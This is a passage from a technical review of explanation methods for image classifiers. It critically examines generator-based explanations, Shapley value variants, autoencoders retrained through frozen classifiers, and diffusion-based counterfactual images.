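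The proof assumes, however, that the data have covariance $I$, meaning that all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Setting $\Sigma=I$ in $x^{*}=\Sigma w$ also gives $x^{*}=w$, so in this case the prior does not affect the direction of $x^{*}$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make this assumption only for the analysis, and their experiments use ordinary images.

With the correlation of 0.8 and the mower classifier, a generator that must reproduce the data exactly would do best with

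$$x_1=\alpha,\qquad x_2=0.8\alpha+0.6\beta$$

These equations give the right variances and correlation, and $\alpha$ completely determines the score, so no other choice could carry more information about the output. Increasing $\alpha$ adds mower and grass together in the same proportions as the adjusted input. Increasing $\beta$ adds only grass and leaves the classifier's output unchanged. This correctly shows that the grass can change without changing the output, which a single adjusted input does not show.

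The same reasoning applies to their experiment with handwritten 3s and 8s, which used one $\alpha$ and seven $\beta$ factors. Changing $\alpha$ altered the strokes that distinguish the two digits and changed the classifier's output. Changing the $\beta$ factors altered thickness and slant but not the output. I think the $\beta$ sweeps would be the stronger evidence if we could be sure they covered enough images, because they show changes that do not affect the output. The $\alpha$ sweep shows only that something among several simultaneous changes does. As the correlation rises towards 1, the 0.6 shrinks to zero and the informative $\beta$ sweep disappears.

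The generator's training data also affects the explanation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues allow the generator to be trained on any dataset and say that the explanation shows which aspects of that dataset matter to the classifier. A dataset with fewer lawns would give an $\alpha$ sweep with less grass, even with the same classifier. They also warn that a generator with too little capacity may explain the classifier less well.

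### True to the model or true to the data

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues favor keeping to realistic combinations because a loan applicant gains nothing from learning that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. If mowers really do come with grass, then a picture with more of both may fairly represent how such scenes vary, and the extra grass may not be the contamination it has seemed so far.

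Researchers had already been arguing about this over Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among its features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes, and averages the changes over every possible order. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that are still hidden. The *observational* version uses values that are likely given the known features. The *interventional* version draws values from the hidden features' overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. For the mower classifier with $a=1$ and the input $(1,1)$, the interventional version assigns 1 to the mower and 0 to the grass, while the observational version assigns them 0.6 and 0.4.

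In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that neither version is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The observational values credited body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues pointed out that this could be useful, since a model may still depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates after someone has removed the attribute.

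Their two main cases favour different versions of Shapley values. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values than by observational ones. This is close to guaranteed, because the test changes one input and leaves the others alone, as the interventional version assumes. In the other case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes, since they can give credit to a gene that the lasso dropped. A different linear model, which shares weight among correlated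 genes, achieved about the same with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the observational values took six hours. So a scientist interested in the genes may do better to fit a different model than to switch to observational values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had taken a firmer position. They distinguish between a feature of the world and the number someone feeds into the algorithm. However mowers and grass are connected outdoors, a user can change one number and leave the other as it was, and only the inputs cause the output. In their first example, two binary features are always equal, and the function returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The observational version gives each feature half of that, while the interventional version gives all of it to the first.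 It can do so because it evaluates the function at inputs such as $(1,0)$, which never occur in the data. Telling the two classifiers apart requires these impossible inputs, and critics of the interventional version object to them.

A realistic account of change requires more than the data distribution. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a linear model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. They argue that season deserves some credit because it affects temperature, so a change of season would change the prediction. If the model instead predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores temperature, the correlation between season and temperature can be the same, but temperature deserves no credit because warming the air doesn't change the season. They also describe a case where two features share a common cause and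 one where each affects the other, and all four cases can produce identical data.

A second model trained on photographs learns which things appear together, but it cannot learn from that alone which one causes the other. In the two-feature example, it always moves the grass to $0.8a$. This would correctly describe the effect of adding a mower if mowers caused grass to grow. But if people take mowers where grass already grows, placing one on concrete adds no grass. The picture's realism therefore justifies the claim that such scenes occur, but the claim that more mower *leads to* more grass needs causal knowledge from elsewhere.

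In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) treat the dispute as several distinct questions. They distinguish four ways a feature can be irrelevant: changing it never changes the function's output, it carries no statistical information about the outcome, leaving it out does not worsen prediction, or intervening on it has no effect. If the outcome is the mower classifier's own score, grass is irrelevant in the first way but still carries information about the score, because it correlates with mowers. At a correlation of 1, either feature is redundant to anyone who knows the other. The only remaining difference is that changing the mower input alone moves the score, while changing the grass input alone does not. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't rank methods against each other unless they address the same kind of irrelevance.

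That seems right, and it settles more of the dispute than one might expect. Someone who wants to know what a classifier responds to is asking about its function, and grass has no effect on that function's output. The search was not at fault for moving the grass, since it maximised the objective it was given. A reader would be mistaken, though, to take everything that changed as something the classifier uses. Chen and colleagues also favour being true to the model whenever the model itself needs explaining, which they say is the case in most applications.

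They hoped future work could avoid the choice by describing the data with independent factors, since the two versions agree when features are independent. The generator with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ does this. But independent factors are not unique, so the trade-off moves into the choice of factors, where it is harder to see. For example, one could take grass as the first factor and the part of the mower variable that grass doesn't predict as the second. The score is then $a(0.8\alpha'+0.6\beta')$, and the same classifier appears to use both factors, with grass the more important.

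### When the generator is also part of the test

A second model can affect the measured faithfulness of an explanation as well as the explanation itself. Many tests remove a feature, let a generator fill the gap, and record how much the classifier's output changes. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and the generator refills the mower value from the grass value. At a correlation of 0.8, the average replacement is 0.8, so the score falls by only $0.2a$ on average. At a correlation of 1, the generator restores the missing value exactly and the score doesn't fall, even though the mower value is the only feature the classifier uses.

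*GRAIL*, the method for time series, uses two tests to guard against dependence on one way of filling gaps. It divides a signal such as a heartbeat into regions and gives each a share of the prediction. Both tests measure how well the ranking of those shares matches the classifier's response when the regions are removed. An on-manifold test has the generator fill the gap with a plausible stretch of signal, while an off-manifold test splices in a replacement without trying to keep the signal realistic. On synthetic data, three generators gave the following scores:

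| Generator | On-manifold faithfulness | Off-manifold faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | -0.092 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The Gaussian process is a simple statistical model of smooth curves, and the other two generators are neural networks. As the generator becomes more expressive, measured faithfulness rises steeply on the off-manifold test and falls on the other test, until the two scores are nearly equal. *GRAIL* attributes this to the learned generators producing fillings that resemble splices. If so, the same change in the fillings that raises the off-manifold score also reduces the contrast between the two tests.

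The evidence for this is limited. It comes from 40 runs on one synthetic dataset, and the diffusion model used an eighth as many permutations as the others to estimate the shares, which probably lowered its on-manifold score. The sizes of the gaps may also partly reflect how well each generator fits the data. The informative regions in this dataset sit on a background of independent noise, which a model of smooth curves represents poorly, and this may explain part of the large gap in the first row.

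The same doubt affects the method's lead over its rivals. In the main comparison on the synthetic data, it scores 0.872 on the on-manifold test, and the best rival scores -0.114. On the off-manifold test it scores -0.184, while most rivals score around 0.5. The default generator, a Gaussian process, both produces the explanations and fills the gaps in the on-manifold test. The researchers checked its fit on two datasets, and it fits the synthetic data much worse than real heartbeats. On the heartbeats, the method scores 0.828 on the on-manifold test and 0.374 on the off-manifold test, so there at least its explanations hold up to some extent under both kinds of removal.

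## Autoencoders trained through a frozen classifier

Most of the methods covered so far leave the second model's prior unchanged. Retraining an autoencoder through a frozen classifier lets the classifier reshape that prior, so the autoencoder's changes to a photograph should then reflect the classifier. Palacio and colleagues tried this with one autoencoder and five classifiers. Their experiments contain a lot of useful evidence, but they don't support the conclusion that high-performing networks such as ResNet may use 10% of their input or less.

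### From copying photographs to helping a classifier

The autoencoder is SegNet, which other researchers designed to label the regions of an image. Its encoder has the layers of the classifier VGG-16, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse. At five points the encoder shrinks its data by max pooling, which keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values. SegNet also records the positions of these values so that the decoder can put them back in the same places. Palacio Bustamante's dissertation, *Towards Interpretable Models for Computer Vision* (2023), gives the compression at the narrowest layer as 6 to 1. That figure leaves out the recorded positions, which give the decoder a lot of additional information. The first pooling step alone records about a million positions for an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

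Palacio and colleagues first trained the whole autoencoder to copy about 92.1 million Flickr photographs, minimising the squared difference between pixels and using each photograph once. They then attached a classifier with frozen weights and trained only the decoder on labelled images. With $E$ for the encoder, $D_\phi$ for the decoder with weights $\phi$, and $y$ for the true label, this second stage solves

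$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(D_\phi(E(x_k))),\,y_k\big)$$

They also tried updating the encoder, but updating the decoder alone gave the best results. The objective no longer requires the output to look like the photograph, but it still roughly does, because the decoder could already reproduce photographs well when this training began.

### Pink casts and checkerboards

The five classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and, as a weak network for comparison, a version of LeNet-5 adapted to larger images. Each had its own decoder. VGG's decoder changed the photographs least. AlexNet's gave them a pink hue and covered them with a regular checkerboard pattern. ResNet's also produced a checkerboard, and it lightened dark areas and darkened bright ones. Inception's changed the brightness in the same way and weakened the blues, leaving a yellow-brown tint,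 but it produced no visible checkerboard.

These patterns cover the whole image, whatever it shows. Palacio Bustamante had considered that a decoder might preserve foreground objects and discard the background. That result might have helped to settle whether a classifier needs the grass under a lawn mower to recognize the mower, but a uniform checkerboard gives no information about this.

The accuracies below are for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, counting only the network's first choice of label.

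| Classifier | Original photographs | Copies from the plain autoencoder | Images from the classifier's own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30% | 31.08% | 34.85% |
| AlexNet | 54.96% | 51.89% | 56.13% |
| VGG-16 | 71.35% | 67.59% | 71.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02% | 71.19% | 74.94% |
| Inception v3 | 77.12% | 74.42% | 76.71% |

Replacing images with the autoencoder's copies lowers every network's accuracy by one to four points, although the copies look nearly perfect. Retraining the decoder raises accuracy above its original level in four of the five networks and recovers most of the loss in Inception. Palacio and colleagues treat the restored accuracy as a guarantee that the altered images are as useful to the classifier as the originals.

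Accuracy higher than the original is hard to explain on that reading. Processing a photograph cannot add information about what was in front of the camera, so the gain has to come from what the decoder learned from the labels. The decoder has thirteen convolutional layers, enough to do part of the classifying itself. It could in principle even encode its own prediction of the label in the image. A 2018 Vitalab reading note on Palacio and colleagues' work attributes most of the improvement to the decoder's additional parameters. In a blog post that October, Palacio and colleagues agreed that the decoder is responsible, but argued that their conclusions still hold because they had only needed the accuracy not to fall.

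The gains are roughly what one would expect if the decoder were helping, since LeNet, the weakest network, gains most and Inception, the strongest, loses a little. The decoders also learned to remove noise. When Palacio and colleagues added random noise to the images, each classifier was more accurate on its own decoder's output than on the noisy images, at every noise level. Copies from the plain autoencoder lowered accuracy. AlexNet became less accurate than LeNet at a moderate noise level, but it stayed more accurate when its own decoder processed the images first. In these cases the accuracy is that of the decoder and classifier together.

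The group's own definition of success is stricter than its test. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, write $\tilde{x}_f$ for the part of an image that the classifier $f$ uses, and require

$$f(\tilde{x}_f)=f(x)$$

This is a demanding form of output agreement, because the classifier must give the altered image the same label as the original even when that label is wrong. ResNet's accuracy rose by 0.92 points, so it changed its answer on at least 460 of the 50,000 images. For LeNet the minimum is 1,275. The true numbers are probably higher, since changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right. Such changes are expected when the decoder is trained towards the correct label instead of the classifier's own answer, but they are a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the classifier's mistakes, because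 the decoder learns to prevent them.

### Swapping images between classifiers

Palacio and colleagues then gave each classifier the images made for the others. Each row below is a decoder and each column a classifier.

| Decoder trained through | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 34.8% | 30.8% | 4.2% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 2.1% | 56.1% | 1.0% | 53.8% | 9.3% |
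| VGG-16 | 29.3% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Inception v3 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 45.6% | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6% | 49.7% | 7.1% | 72.5% | 74.9% |

The results are far from symmetrical. ResNet reaches 73.0% on the images made for VGG, while VGG reaches only 7.1% on the images made for ResNet. To compare such pairs, Palacio and colleagues define a relative rate of change. Let $\text{acc}(i\to j)$ be the accuracy of classifier $j$ on images from the decoder of classifier $i$. The rate is

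$$\text{RRC}(i\to j)=\frac{\text{acc}(i\to j)}{\min\big(\text{acc}(i\to i),\,\text{acc}(j\to j)\big)}$$

This comes to 1.02 for ResNet on VGG's images and 0.099 for VGG on ResNet's images. They arranged the classifiers in a hierarchy based on which pairs exceed a chosen threshold, with VGG as the network that uses its input most fully. They took the 0.099 to mean that the part of the input all the networks rely on can be as small as 10%, and then said that ResNet may use 10% or less.

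The rate of 0.099 is one accuracy divided by another, so it doesn't measure the share of the input that ResNet's decoder kept. On the same images, the rate is 0.89 for AlexNet and 0.97 for Inception, although the share kept is the same. ResNet's rate on LeNet's images is 1.36, and a share can't exceed 1.

LeNet's images also show that a classifier can score low even when the relevant information is present. VGG recognises about 4% of them and ResNet 47%, so they must contain evidence that VGG cannot use in that form. The same is true of ResNet's images, on which VGG fails and Inception does almost as well as ResNet.

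In eighteen of the twenty pairings of a classifier with another network's decoder, the classifier does worse than on the plain autoencoder's copies. The exceptions are AlexNet and ResNet, which both gain nearly two points with VGG's decoder. So retraining a decoder for one network usually made its images harder for the others to classify. Either the decoder removed details that the other networks use, or it added patterns that interfere with their classification. The cross-test cannot separate these explanations, but it might help to lay ResNet's checkerboard over otherwise unchanged photographs and see whether VGG's accuracy falls sharply.

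### Counting information in pixels

Palacio and colleagues also measured information without using accuracy. They used normalised mutual information, which scores how much one image's pixel values reveal about another's. They compared each photograph with its reconstruction, then compared the same decoder's reconstructions of different photographs. A decoder that preserves a lot of information should score high on the first comparison and low on the second.

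The plain autoencoder preserved the most of the original image, followed by the decoders for VGG, Inception, LeNet, ResNet and AlexNet. This order matches neither the networks' accuracy nor their size. ResNet's and AlexNet's decoders also made unrelated photographs more alike, which Palacio and colleagues attribute to the checkerboard pattern. A pixel with the same value in every image carries no information about the label, so if a classifier does just as well with that constant value, it didn't need the original one.

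That reasoning is sound if the pattern replaces the original values. If the decoder adds the pattern to them instead, the photograph is still there, but the score may not distinguish the two cases. Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a decoder adds 1 at the same randomly chosen half of the positions in every image. Subtracting the pattern recovers the photograph exactly. But a measure that pools all the pixels of an image, regardless of position, gives only 0.5 of a possible 1 bit of shared information between the photograph and the result. Between the results for two unrelated photographs it gives 0.25 bits, compared with zero between the photographs themselves. This matches what Palacio and colleagues observed for ResNet and AlexNet, even though this decoder loses no information. The peaks they found in the colour histograms suggest that real decoders replace some of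 the original values and add to others.

Palacio Bustamante's dissertation states the claim more carefully, as an upper bound on the information a classifier uses, but it does not distinguish the information a classifier uses from the information it needs. A classifier that recognises lawn mowers by their shape and by the grass may score just as well after a decoder has erased the grass, because the shape is enough. It would still respond to both in an ordinary photograph. At best, the experiment puts an upper bound on the information needed to reach a given accuracy with the help of a retrained decoder.

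A constant pattern may also affect the classifier instead of marking places it ignores. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) attached fixed patterns to many images and tested them on a ResNet-50, using "predictive power" to measure how well each pattern predicts its class. A pattern for the black widow spider, covering 5% of the image, scored 0.77, and one for the tench, a fish, scored 0.61. A map of the regions that influenced the network's decision shifted towards the tench pattern wherever it appeared. Each of these patterns belongs to one class, whereas a decoder's checkerboard appears on every image and so cannot favour the right label. The checkerboard could still shift the activations into a range where the classifier works better.

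The training objective gives some reason to suspect this. If the classifier's output does not depend on a pixel, the gradient at that pixel is zero, and the pixel contributes nothing to the decoder's next update. Training therefore doesn't push the decoder to preserve the pixel's value or to erase it. The value can change only as a side effect of updates driven by other pixels. The objective contains no penalty for keeping information that doesn't help the classifier, though Palacio and colleagues expected the decoder to disregard it.

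### Where the checkerboard comes from

Readers soon proposed a more mundane cause for the checkerboards: deconvolution, which image generators often use to enlarge their data. Deconvolution spreads each value over a small window of output pixels. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena et al., 2016) explains that when the window's width isn't divisible by the stride (the step between windows), some pixels receive more contributions than their neighbours. In two dimensions, this unevenness forms a checkerboard.

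Palacio and colleagues replied that SegNet enlarges its data by putting values back in their recorded positions, and their project page opens with a denial about deconvolutions. The dissertation does mention transposed convolutions, another name for deconvolutions, in the decoder, but with a stride of 1 they would cause no uneven overlap, so the statements may not conflict. Palacio and colleagues also said that the plain autoencoder produces no checkerboard and that neither VGG's decoder nor Inception's really does. This is a good argument because all five decoders have the same architecture and starting weights, so the decoder's design alone cannot explain why only some of them produce the pattern.

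A reader gave a better version of the objection in *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, a thread on the fast.ai forum. Backpropagation through a convolutional layer is itself a deconvolution, so the classifier's gradient can contain a checkerboard before it reaches the decoder. The pictures fit the way windows overlap in each classifier's first layer. AlexNet's windows are 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, so each pixel lies under 4, 6 or 9 of them. ResNet's are 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, so the count is 9, 12 or 16. VGG's are 3 pixels wide with a stride of 1, so every pixel away from the edges lies under 9.

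Palacio conceded in the thread that the effect can arise this way, but offered Inception as a counterexample. Its first layer uses windows of width 3 with a stride of 2, so a pixel falls under 1, 2 or 4 windows. This coverage is more uneven than AlexNet's or ResNet's, yet the images have no visible checkerboard. The reader guessed that Inception's later layers, where branches with different strides run in parallel, even out the gradient, but nobody in the thread tested this.

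If the strides cause the checkerboard, it comes from the classifier and not from the autoencoder. But it would reflect a design choice made before training, so it would reveal little about what the classifier learned. Repeating the procedure on a classifier with random weights would show how much of the pattern the strides produce alone.

### Why VGG comes out on top

VGG's decoder changes the photographs least, preserves the most information by the pixel measure and makes the images that work best for other classifiers. But SegNet, the autoencoder, consists of two copies of VGG-16. Its layers may suit VGG so well that small adjustments are enough, while other classifiers need larger changes. In that case the ranking would partly reflect the choice of autoencoder.

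This alternative is untested. Palacio and colleagues retrained a single autoencoder and left lighter replacements for SegNet to future work. The dissertation's appendix adds more reconstructions, enlarged details and hierarchies for other thresholds, but no other autoencoders and no repeated runs with different random seeds. VGG loses 3.76 points on SegNet's plain copies, more than any other classifier, so it is not especially suited to SegNet's output, which counts against the alternative.

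That loss suggests that VGG may be unusually sensitive to anything odd in an image. It scores below 8% on the images made for LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet. A decoder trained to keep such a classifier accurate can't change the images much, so the other classifiers will also do well on them. VGG would then rank first because of this sensitivity, whether or not it uses more of the image than the others do.

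Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) come closest to a test in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*. They trained networks to repair damaged images using the gradient of a frozen classifier, as Palacio and colleagues had done, but also trained them to keep the output close to the undamaged image. When the task was to enlarge small images, VGG correctly classified 50.2% of the images enlarged by a network trained without a classifier's gradient, 58.2% when the gradient came from ResNet-18, and 61.9% when it came from VGG itself. So training an image processor through a ResNet can help VGG a great deal. According to their appendix, other classifiers benefit less when the objective has no term for image quality.

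The experiments also differ in that Liu and colleagues started from damaged images, which leave room for improvement, and used a different second model. Still, their results make it less likely that VGG fails on ResNet's images because ResNet needs so little of a photograph. The missing constraint on the decoder seems a better explanation. Their tests also give slight evidence that VGG is sensitive. Ordinary repair of heavily compressed images raised the accuracy of four classifiers but lowered VGG's from 43.9% to 42.4%.

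Liu and colleagues also tried an objective that seems better suited to explanation. It rewards outputs to which the classifier responds as it does to the undamaged image, rather than outputs that get the correct label. This would reward a decoder for preserving the classifier's mistakes. In the enlargement task, VGG still reached 61.0%.

### The same autoencoders as a defence

Folz and colleagues, from the same group, used these retrained autoencoders, which they called structure-to-signal networks, to defend classifiers against attack. An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradient can find faint changes to an image that make the classifier mislabel it. With a retrained autoencoder in front of the classifier, an attacker who computed the gradient through both networks had much less success. The plain autoencoder gave less protection.

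To find out why, Folz and colleagues mapped where in the image the gradient is large and compared the maps for different combinations of networks, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. The map for ResNet-50 with its retrained autoencoder scored 0.46 against the map for the autoencoder alone, but only 0.17 against the map for ResNet alone. With the plain autoencoder instead, the similarity to ResNet's own map was almost the same, at 0.18. So gradients that pass through the autoencoder mostly take on its structure, and training it through the classifier does not prevent this. Anyone who computes a gradient at the input of such a pair to learn which features the classifier uses will largely see where the autoencoder has trouble copying the image, which is mainly at edges.

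These gradients carry some information about the class, because the maps change when they are computed for a different label. The similarity between the map for the true label and the map for a random one was 0.50 with the retrained autoencoder and 0.34 for ResNet alone. Folz and colleagues' description of the gradients as free of class information is therefore too strong.

They also simulated an attacker who gets around the defence by computing the gradient on the classifier alone and then sending the altered image through the autoencoder. For two of the three types of attack, the protection disappeared. In one example, ResNet's accuracy was zero both with and without the autoencoder. The retrained decoder evidently lets through very faint details that matter to the classifier, even though it covers the image with a checkerboard. This is some of the better evidence that the decoder keeps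 what the classifier responds to, but the same attack would have to be tried on the plain autoencoder to tell whether the retraining is the reason.

Finally, Folz and colleagues checked whether the attacks showed the same hierarchy of classifiers. They reasoned that if one classifier's signal includes another's, an attack on the first should also fool the second. VGG's place in the hierarchy suggests that attacks on it should transfer best, but attacks on ResNet did. VGG was the easiest to fool, followed by ResNet, AlexNet and Inception. Folz and colleagues say this agrees with the earlier results, but Inception, the hardest to fool, comes directly after VGG in the order by mutual information. VGG's position fits the idea that it is simply more sensitive.

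### Other networks and other data

The 2023 dissertation still uses the five convolutional classifiers from the 2018 paper. A vision transformer would be a good classifier to test next. This later design usually starts by cutting the image into patches that don't overlap. Uneven overlap can't arise in that step, so a fine checkerboard in the resulting images would need another explanation.

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*. They retrained a sentence autoencoder through frozen classifiers, covering three tasks and four models, and looked at how the sentences changed. They also had it rephrase sentences so that the classifier would predict the opposite label, and recovered some quirks that other researchers had already reported. The work on images lacks this kind of check because nobody knew in advance what the decoders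 should find.

The autoencoder has a prior in the sense used here, because it learned to generate sentences before the classifier had any influence on it. Pfeiffer and colleagues say that their method reveals a model's preferences "without imposing any prior", which is fair in the sense that the researcher need not decide beforehand which preferences to look for.

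## Counterfactual images made with diffusion models

The autoencoders that Palacio and colleagues retrained covered whole photographs with tints and checkerboards that few people can interpret. Diffusion models make changes that are much easier to interpret, such as making a face smile or turning a zebra into a brown horse. Researchers use these models mainly to turn photographs into counterfactual images, and they usually keep the diffusion model's weights and prior fixed. Ideally, the classifier would determine what changes and the diffusion model would only keep the picture realistic, but information about the target class often comes from other sources too.

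### From a neutral face to a smile

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which they believed was the first method of this kind. They trained a diffusion model on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, without giving it any labels. The explained network was a DenseNet-121 that predicts whether a person is smiling, or whether they are young. To turn a neutral face into a smiling one, DiME works as follows:

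1. It adds noise to the photograph, up to step 60 of 200. Fine detail disappears, but the coarse layout of the face survives.
2. The diffusion model removes all the noise without any guidance, which gives a clean preview.
3. The classifier receives the preview. Software computes the gradient of a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident of a smile and rises as the preview moves away from the original photograph.
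4. This gradient shifts the noisy image, and the diffusion model removes one step of noise from it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left. If the classifier still reports no smile, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier's part of the loss. It counts the attempt as a failure after three settings.

Each preview needs its own run of denoising, so one picture takes about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model. The previews are worth the extra computation because an ordinary classifier has not been trained on noisy images. When Jeanneret and colleagues computed the gradient on the noisy image instead, only 19.7% of the labels flipped, compared with 97.9% for the full method.

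An exact gradient in step 4 would have to travel back through every denoising step of the preview, which takes too much memory. DiME uses a shortcut. Let $z_t$ be the noisy image, $x_t$ its preview and $\alpha_t$ a number that shrinks as the noise grows. Adding noise to the preview would give $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Solving for $x_t$ and differentiating gives

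$$\nabla_{z_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}L$$

The classifier's gradient therefore reaches the noisy image unchanged except in size, and the diffusion model's influence comes from the denoising that follows.

The amount of starting noise controls how much of the image the diffusion model can change. The model has to regenerate whatever the noise erased, whether or not it affects the classifier's output. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed slight changes to pendants and hands that probably have nothing to do with smiling or with the classifier.

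They also ran the diffusion model from the same starting noise without guidance. This *prior-only baseline* shows what the second model produces when the explained network has no influence on it. Only 8.6% of the labels flipped, but the images were nearly as realistic as DiME's, with a score of 53.2 against 50.2 (lower is better), and nearly as close to the originals, with an average pixel change of 0.049 against 0.043. The comparison isn't quite even, because DiME's figures cover only successful counterfactuals. DiME also had a term that rewards closeness to the original, which the researchers think explains its better realism. A run with that term but without the classifier would be a fairer baseline, and it might close the gap entirely.

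### A correlation score that leaves out the classifier

A classifier may rely on something that accompanies the target attribute, such as lipstick in photographs of smiling people, and a good counterfactual should reveal this. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out that one standard score, the mean number of attributes changed, penalises a method for doing so, because a picture that adds both a smile and lipstick changes two attributes.

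Their alternative is called Correlation Difference. It relies on an oracle, a separate network that recognises the attributes in CelebA. For a target attribute $q$ and any other attribute $a$, let $c_{q,a}$ be the correlation between the two in the dataset's labels. Let $c^{M}_{q,a}$ be the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to them, as the oracle sees them. The score is the total gap:

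$$\text{CD}_q=\sum_a\big|c_{q,a}-c^{M}_{q,a}\big|$$

DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE, an earlier method that searches the latent codes of a VAE, scored 2.33, where lower is better. DiME had looked clearly better on the older measure, which counts changed attributes, with 3.72 against DiVE's 4.63.

But $c_{q,a}$ describes the photographs, not the classifier. Suppose that half the people in the photographs smile, half have high cheekbones, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. Suppose also that the classifier responds only to the mouth. A method that changes only the mouth produces no correlation and adds 0.5 to its score. A second method flips every smile and redraws the cheekbones so that they match the smile as often as they do in real photographs. Its correlation is 0.63, which adds only 0.13. (The correlation exceeds 0.5 because the method flips every smile, whereas two random photographs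 differ in smiling only half the time.) The second method gets the better score because it also changes the cheekbones, which the classifier ignores. A diffusion model trained on the same photographs will tend to make that kind of change.

### Help from a robust classifier

DiME handled small images of faces and two yes-or-no questions. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues applied a method called DVCE to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They objected to an earlier method because its generator had been trained with class labels, and so contained its own information about each class. They wrote that information about the class "should ideally come only from the classifier itself", so they used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels.

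When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion model only with the gradient of the classifier being explained, a strong, modern Swin transformer, the photographs hardly changed, much as in an adversarial attack. They therefore added a robust classifier, a ResNet-50 trained partly on attacked images so that faint changes would no longer make it misclassify an image. Changing an image along the gradient of such a network tends to produce recognisable parts of objects.

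DVCE combines the two gradients geometrically. It imagines a cone with an angle of 30° around the explained classifier's gradient and moves the robust classifier's gradient to the nearest direction inside it. If the robust gradient starts outside the cone, the result points along

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\hat v+\sin 30^\circ\,\hat w_\perp$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction of the explained classifier's gradient and $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length one. Since $u$ stays within 30° of $\hat v$, a small enough step along it still raises the explained classifier's score.

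The visible changes in the picture probably come mostly from the robust classifier, even though the explained classifier's contribution is longer, at 0.87 against 0.5. Used alone, the explained classifier's gradient barely changed the photographs, while the robust classifier's gradient produced clear features of the target class. The explained classifier may add changes that help produce the target label but are too faint for a viewer to see.

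Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. They measured the angle between the gradients of the explained classifier and the robust classifier while DVCE made 100 counterfactuals, and it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. DVCE therefore nearly always has to move the robust gradient, which they take as a sign that the robust classifier shapes the result. This is weak evidence on its own, because the images consist of 196,608 numbers, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. Their pictures are more persuasive. For six changes, such as hen to rooster, they ran DVCE with both classifiers and then with the robust one alone, and the explained classifier made little visible difference. Six examples may not be typical, so it would help to know how often the explained classifier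 gives the target label to images made with the robust classifier alone.

This affects how one reads the comparisons between classifiers. Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for three ordinary networks and found that, when the target was a stupa or a church, all three seemed to treat roofs and towers as the most prominent feature. The same robust ResNet-50 helped produce all three sets of pictures, so it may have caused the agreement. The main scores and the user study for DVCE can't resolve this either, because they explained the robust ResNet-50 itself, and the method omits the cone in that case.

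### Keeping only the gradients that agree

Farid and colleagues wanted to do without a robust classifier, so they took the second opinion from the diffusion model. Their method, LDCE, uses a diffusion model that has learned from labels or captions and can also work without them. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its two estimates is the gradient of a classifier:

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

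This classifier is called implicit because nobody trained it separately. It gives the direction of change that would make a picture look more like a "rooster" according to the diffusion model.

LDCE works on the compressed codes of an autoencoder. At each location in the code, it measures the angle between the explained classifier's gradient and the implicit classifier's. If the angle is above a threshold (45° to 55°, depending on the dataset), LDCE sets the explained classifier's gradient to zero there to remove the noise that leads to adversarial changes. Farid and colleagues got only invisible changes when they searched the codes without a diffusion model, so restricting the search to an autoencoder's codes doesn't remove this noise by itself.

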